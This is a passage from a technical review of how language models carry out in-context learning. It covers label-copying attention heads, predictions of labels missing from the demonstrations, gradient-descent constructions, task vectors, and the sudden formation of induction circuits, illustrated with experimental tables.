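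Removing vulnerability heads or susceptible heads usually improved accuracy, while removing random heads reduced it. The largest relative improvement was 11.1%, from removing eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B, but removing five gave no improvement and removing ten gave 8.2%. Removing five susceptible heads improved Qwen3-0.6B by 10.3%, but no set of heads removed from Qwen3-4B improved accuracy by more than 2%. These heads contribute to the errors but don't explain most of them.

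In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared ten of their top twenty susceptible heads but only four of their top twenty vulnerability heads. So the susceptible heads, which are the later ones, may handle conflicts more generally. The attention measure averages over all of a demonstration's tokens, so neither score separates the answer from the rest of the demonstration. The heads could be reading the wrong rule at the answer or elsewhere in the demonstration.

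### The label that never appears

An attention head that copies labels from the prompt can't produce a label that isn't there, but models sometimes do. In Bai and colleagues' experiments with encyclopedia entries, Llama 33B gave many answers that were missing from the demonstrations, but the instruction listed every possible label. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* tested the harder case, with no instruction and eight demonstrations whose labels all differed from the correct one. It counted an answer as correct only if the correct label was the model's first choice among all tokens in its vocabulary.

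| Average accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | Correct label absent | Ordinary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.0 | 14.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3-8B | 7.7 | 21.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3-13B, instruction-tuned | 27.2 | 32.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 24.3 | 48.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 33.4 | 74.4 |

On average, demonstrations help even when none of them shows the right answer, which copying can't explain. But accuracy is far lower than with ordinary demonstrations, which would be hard to explain if the labels in the prompt hardly mattered. When a task has only two labels, leaving out the right one means that all eight demonstrations carry the same wrong label, and an attention head that copies it would push the model towards the wrong answer. On one set of film reviews, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 63.5% without demonstrations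 to 29.6% with them. Five of the six models never produced the missing label when it was "subjective" or "objective".

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) asked models for famous people's professions after four demonstrations, none of which showed the correct profession. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers added the correct profession to the prompt, and they conclude that induction heads are useful only when it is there. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025) reports considerable accuracy on missing labels in a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, even though its induction heads were almost inactive. However, the model may have learned the label names in training, which used the same set of question types.

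The paper on information removal proposes that demonstrations help the model discard information the task doesn't need. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the task is to give the person's gender, "Male". Its state at the last token contains both facts, and demonstrations would suppress the irrelevant one. The answer can then come from what the model already represents about the query, without any copy of the label.

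To test whether removal could be enough, the researchers inserted a filter into prompts without demonstrations. It multiplies the last token's hidden state $h$ by two matrices:

$$h \rightarrow h\,W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$$

The first matrix compresses the state to a few numbers and the second expands it back to its original size. In Llama 3.2-1B, whose states have 2,048 dimensions, a filter that compressed them to two numbers greatly improved accuracy on film reviews. But the researchers trained the filter on 2,048 labelled examples, and it can add information as well as remove it. After they retrained only $W_{\text{dec}}$, the model answered "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative" with 84% accuracy. The filter must have supplied those label names, since they weren't in the prompt.

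The evidence from ordinary prompts is better. The researchers measured how much of the variation between hidden states lay in the directions the filter keeps, and this share rose as they added demonstrations. They then removed attention heads one at a time to find the ones that raised the share, which they call denoising heads. (Cho and colleagues' label denoising is a different process.) Few of these heads were among those that attend most to labels, and the one they examined in detail attended almost entirely to the query's own text.

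The next table shows what happened when they removed the denoising heads together, or the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, correct label present | 73.4 | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, correct label absent | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3-8B, correct label present | 80.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
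| Llama 3-8B, correct label absent | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |

Accuracy on missing labels fell almost to zero in the smallest model but stayed between 7.5% and 37.5% in the other four. The search for heads covered only some of the layers in those four models, so it may have missed some. Even so, the results don't establish that removal explains everything that copying doesn't.

These results fit a mechanism that works alongside the reading of labels. In Llama 3-8B, removing the denoising heads lowered accuracy by 5 points when the correct label was in the prompt and by 14 when it wasn't, as we'd expect if copying makes up for part of the loss. The researchers say induction heads contribute more to accuracy. Information removal also doesn't explain how the model determines what to discard. Like the task-learning heads, denoising heads may get this information indirectly from the demonstrations'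 labels. Random labels weakened the removal, so it depends at least partly on the labels' content.

When a prompt pairs countries with capitals, models do well even though the correct capital is normally absent from the demonstrations. No filter improved on the model's performance without demonstrations for this task, although one did for professions. The researchers argue that many people share a profession, so the model can discard what distinguishes them, whereas each country has its own capital. Having only about 200 countries to train a filter on may also have contributed to the failure. A task vector that specifies which fact to recall is a more natural explanation for capitals.

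None of these alternatives would help with invented labels. If the foo/bar prompt had no lines about food, and so never included "foo", the model could not arrive at "foo" for rice by recalling a fact or by discarding irrelevant information.

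## Transformers built or trained on synthetic tasks

The experiments so far examine what an already trained language model stores. Researchers can also build a small transformer by hand or train one on an artificial task. If a hand-built model solves the task by storing each input-label pair at its label token, then such storage is enough for the task. Training a small model shows under what conditions it learns to store pairs this way. Neither method shows that a large language model works the same way, because a large model may have other ways to solve the task and learned from very different data.

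### Joining each input to its answer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which one attention layer performs a step of gradient descent, the method normally used to train neural networks. Each demonstration in their task is a list of numbers $x_i$ with an answer $y_i = Wx_i$. The matrix $W$ changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict the answer for a query $x_q$. Starting from a guess of $W = 0$, one gradient step on the squared error over $N$ demonstrations gives

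$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat{y} = \Delta W\,x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. An attention head without the softmax computes the same sum if its keys are the inputs $x_i$, its values are the answers $y_i$ and its query vector is $x_q$.

An attention head computes the key and value for a position from the same hidden state, so $x_i$ and $y_i$ both have to be in that state. In an ordinary prompt they are separate tokens, and an earlier layer has to join them. Von Oswald and colleagues show that one attention layer can do this. They also trained a two-layer model on separate tokens. Shortly before the model's error dropped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend strongly on the next token. The trained model did as well as one step of gradient descent, not two, as we'd expect if the first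 layer only joined the pairs.

In this construction, however, the input's position copies the answer from a later position, so the pair ends up at the input and not at the label. Causal masking prevents this in the language models discussed so far. Dong et al. analyse a variant in which the input is copied to the answer's position. But they constrain the first layer so that answers can't be copied elsewhere, so their theorem assumes the direction of copying.

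The evidence that training finds the gradient step is strong within a narrow setting. With ten demonstrations of ten numbers each, a trained layer without softmax made almost the same predictions as one gradient step. Its weights matched the construction after a correction for scale. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. A single layer with softmax, which real language models use, could not match the gradient step. Two heads can approximate it if one output is subtracted from the other.

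### Telling a gradient step from a lookup

As von Oswald and colleagues point out, the formula for $\hat{y}$ is a kind of lookup, because it weights each stored answer by how similar its input is to the query. With one step from zero, both accounts put the input together with its answer at the label position.

They come apart when there are several steps. In the construction, each layer subtracts from every stored answer the part that the current rule already explains, and the next layer works on the error that is left. Suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query is 3, and $\eta$ is 0.2:

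| Layers completed | Stored with the first input | Stored with the second input | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

The prediction approaches 6, the right answer. A softmax lookup takes a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it can never go above 4.

Labels such as foo and bar don't allow this kind of extrapolation, but an experimenter could look at the stored values instead. If the first answer changes from 2 to 4, the value stored with the second input after one layer becomes 1.6 instead of 2, even though the second demonstration is unchanged. In a lookup, the stored value would be 4 in both cases. The equivalent test in a language model would change an early demonstration and check whether the value at a later, unchanged label shifts by the amount that error correction predicts. Hu and colleagues' finding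 that signals from later answers compensate for errors in earlier ones suggests that such a shift might occur, but processes other than gradient descent would also produce this correlation.

Gao and Gao conclude that their circuit is a lookup with no step that resembles a gradient update. But a single gradient step starting from zero is also a lookup, so their results can be evidence only against repeated error correction.

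### A task vector as a single demonstration

Dong et al. extend the same kind of model to explain task vectors. They add a blank token between each input and its answer to represent the arrow. In the solutions they analyse, the first layer joins each input with its answer and writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations at every arrow. If the weights are $\beta_i$, the sum contains $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. This sum acts as one artificial demonstration, $\bar{x} \rightarrow \bar{y}$, when inserted into a prompt without demonstrations.

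A model that takes one gradient step on this demonstration learns the rank-one matrix $\bar{y}\bar{x}^{\top}$, up to a constant. Its prediction for a query $x_q$ is $\bar{y}\,(\bar{x}\cdot x_q)$, which always lies along $\bar{y}$, so the query can change only the prediction's size and sign.

This is not enough for tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b", because the same matrix would have to take $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. All its outputs lie along one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. One vector can therefore handle only copying and negation.

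Dong et al. tested this in Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table gives a selection of their results, with the accuracy from the task vector after the accuracy from the ordinary prompt:

| Task | One direction | Reverse direction | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100%, 91% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99%, 95% | 100%, 97% | 80%, 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88%, 78% | 94%, 89% | 76%, 51% |
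| English to French | 83%, 84% | 82%, 70% | 54%, 35% |

The letter task is the clearest case, because with the task vector the model gave the right letter but could not determine which case to use. The French result is weaker evidence, because the ordinary prompt also did badly when the directions were mixed. As predicted, the vector did well at copying (98%). It also reached 73% on antonyms. Dong et al. treat antonyms as negation, but this requires the model to represent "happy" and "sad" as opposite vectors, which accuracy alone can't show.

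The theory rests on strong assumptions. The model has no softmax, its inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, and its weights keep inputs, answers and positions separate. Every arrow can also attend to later demonstrations. The main theorem shows that the loss is flat, or arbitrarily close to flat, at solutions of this form. It doesn't show that these solutions are the best ones or that training will reach them, although the weights of trained models looked similar. The sums at the arrows don't improve predictions in the basic model, but they become useful as backup copies when training randomly deletes tokens.

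A real model also has many nonlinear layers after the point where a researcher inserts the vector. If the model had learned "switch the case" as a single operation, a vector could select that operation, and the rank-one limit would not apply. The failures in Llama-7B suggest that the vectors don't select such an operation for these tasks. Since the full prompt solves the letter task perfectly, the model must get something from the demonstrations that the vector at the end lacks. This is consistent with the model storing task information across the demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the information is stored at the labels.

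In Llama-13B, adding vectors at every arrow of a prompt with one to four demonstrations, rather than adding a single vector, raised accuracy on the two-way tasks by only 1.3 to 2.1 points, so the tasks remained difficult.

The foo/bar task needs only rank one. If food and foo are +1 and film and bar are −1, a single number describes the rule. But the weights $\beta_i$ depend on a demonstration's position, not its content. With two lines of each class and equal weights, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are both zero, so the artificial demonstration carries no information. A lookup at the label tokens avoids this because it keeps the demonstrations separate until the query is processed.

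### Why the circuit forms suddenly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies how a small transformer with two attention-only layers learns such a lookup. Each sequence had two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query picture that matched one of the two. The labels came from a set of five and changed at random between sequences, so the model could only get the right one from the context.

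Early in training, the model's accuracy plateaued at 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not to match labels to pictures. In the terms used for language models, task recognition came before task learning. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The model also handled characters and label pairs not seen in training.

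The model had formed an induction circuit. In most of the experiments, each character had only one picture, so the query was identical to an earlier picture. The stored key could therefore be the picture itself, but such a key would not be enough for the foo/bar prompt.

Reddy (2023) had earlier tracked the formation of this circuit with progress measures, which are quantities computed from the model's activations during training. Singh and colleagues object that these measures only show which changes occur together. They instead use clamping, which fixes one part of the circuit to its finished behaviour from the start of training, and see how quickly the model learns the rest. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) also found this two-layer circuit, using a task that includes Reddy's as a special case.

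The sudden improvement makes sense if several parts are useful only together. For example, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ might be trained to have a product of 1, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate of $bc\,(1-abc)$. If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and $a$ is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, or about 90 times as high. Each number therefore grows slowly while the others are small, and all of them speed up once they have grown a little.

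Singh and colleagues found three such parts: copying the picture's content to the label position, matching the query against it, and copying the label to the output. The abrupt phase lasted about 200,000 training steps without clamping, and about 75,000 when they supplied the whole first layer ready-made. When they supplied everything needed for matching, including the first layer, the model smoothly learned to copy labels, with no plateau. Storing information at labels therefore helps little until the model can read that information, and the two abilities develop together.

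The training data also affected the timing in a way consistent with these parts. Training with more kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, while training with more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. However, the parts may not always develop smoothly on their own. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds phase transitions even when a one-layer model learns to copy from the previous position.

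The small model also shows that removing heads one at a time could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that none of them matter. Removing any one of its eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by at most 1%, but the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together.

### A circuit built by hand

Gao and Gao set the weights of a three-layer model to implement the circuit they had traced in pretrained models. The first layer writes the classes and marks repeated labels, the second combines these marks into the repeat signal, and the third reads the labels.

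On prompts with repeated labels, the model preferred the right label by 0.83 nats. Without the heads that write the classes, this margin was zero. On prompts with no repeated labels, 67% of the reading heads' attention went to the sink, but the margin was still 0.24 nats. Removing the repeat detector when the model processed prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin to 0.39 nats, and adding the signal back restored the margin.

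Storage at labels is therefore sufficient for the task, and the repeat signal strengthens the answer but isn't strictly necessary. However, the model is given the class of each sentence as a separate part of the hidden state. A language model has to infer that bread and rice both belong to food, and the construction doesn't show how.

### Small models trained from scratch

Gao and Gao also trained models with four layers and 3.4 million parameters. Their artificial language had 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes, and a sentence was three words with exactly one class in common. For example, one word might belong to "food" and "red", another to "food" and "old", and the third to "food" and "small". Different sentences can share a class without sharing a word, so matching identical words isn't enough. Each prompt had two to six demonstrations, with new labels drawn from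 a set of 32.

As in Singh and colleagues' experiments, the models learned abruptly, here between 8,000 and 30,000 steps. They ended with margins near 10 nats. Swapping the hidden state at a label changed the answer by 7 to 11 nats in every run, and one or two heads in the last layer read the label states. The swap shows that the models use these states, but it is evidence that the states store a class only where the two swapped states share a label.

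None of the first six models developed a repeat signal. Three were trained only on prompts with repeated labels. The other three were trained on prompts with and without repeated labels, but looking up the label always gave the right answer. Training therefore did not reward any of the models for distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that reading unrepeated labels never paid off. Half of the prompts had repeated labels and worked as before. In the other half no label repeated, and the right answer was a random label that wasn't in the demonstrations. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed the signal. To test whether the models used it, the researchers added it to prompts without repeats and pushed the state in the opposite direction on prompts with repeats. The table gives the margins in nats, with the result of a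 random push of the same size in brackets:

| Model | Labels repeat | Same, pushed towards "no repeat" | No label repeats | Same, pushed towards "repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mixture | 8.8 | 8.9 (8.8) | 8.8 | 8.7 (8.7) |
| New data, run 1 | 9.1 | 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 | 1.8 (1.5) |
| New data, run 2 | 9.0 | 1.1 (5.8) | 2.3 | 8.0 (1.8) |
| New data, run 3 | 8.7 | 8.1 (7.1) | 2.0 | 4.0 (0.9) |
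| New data, run 4 | 8.7 | 7.3 (8.2) | 2.0 | 2.9 (1.9) |

The difference in margins is consistent across runs, but the effect of the push varies. It was strong in both directions only in run 2, and weak in run 4, which had trained for half as long. The direction that separates the two kinds of prompt evidently carries only part of the signal in most runs.

The experiment shows that a penalty for reading unrepeated labels can produce a repeat signal. Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have such a signal for a similar reason, because in ordinary text labels that never repeat are poor evidence of a consistent rule. This is plausible, but they would need to examine or change the pretraining data to test it.

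### The order of emergence in OLMo-2

To see when the parts appear in real language models, Gao and Gao tested published checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2's training, six from the one-billion-parameter model and five from the seven-billion-parameter model. They used four-demonstration prompts with and without repeated labels.

| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B (21 billion to 4 trillion tokens) | OLMo-2 7B (42 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens) |
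|---|---|---|
| Gives a label when labels repeat | From the first checkpoint | From the first checkpoint |
| Usually gives no label when none repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Already present at the first checkpoint |
| Prefers the right label when none repeats | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

They conclude that copying comes first, withholding second and matching by class last. However, neither model was observed going through all three stages. The smaller one never reaches the last stage, and the larger one already has the first two when the measurements begin. The evidence for the last stage is also weak. At 630 billion tokens, the larger model was right on 20 of 30 prompts, and random guessing between two labels would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

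*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) supports the first part of the order. In two models of about a billion parameters, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion training tokens, while the attention sink was halfway to its final strength after 264 billion tokens in one model and 419 billion in the other. In Gao and Gao's account, withholding a label depends on the sink, so it should develop later than copying.

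Gao and Gao say that the parts must develop in this order because they depend on one another. A model does need something to copy before it can usefully withhold labels, and it needs stored classes before it can match them. But their own small models learned to match by class without ever developing the repeat signal, so withholding doesn't have to come before matching. If it does come first in language models, the training data is probably the reason.
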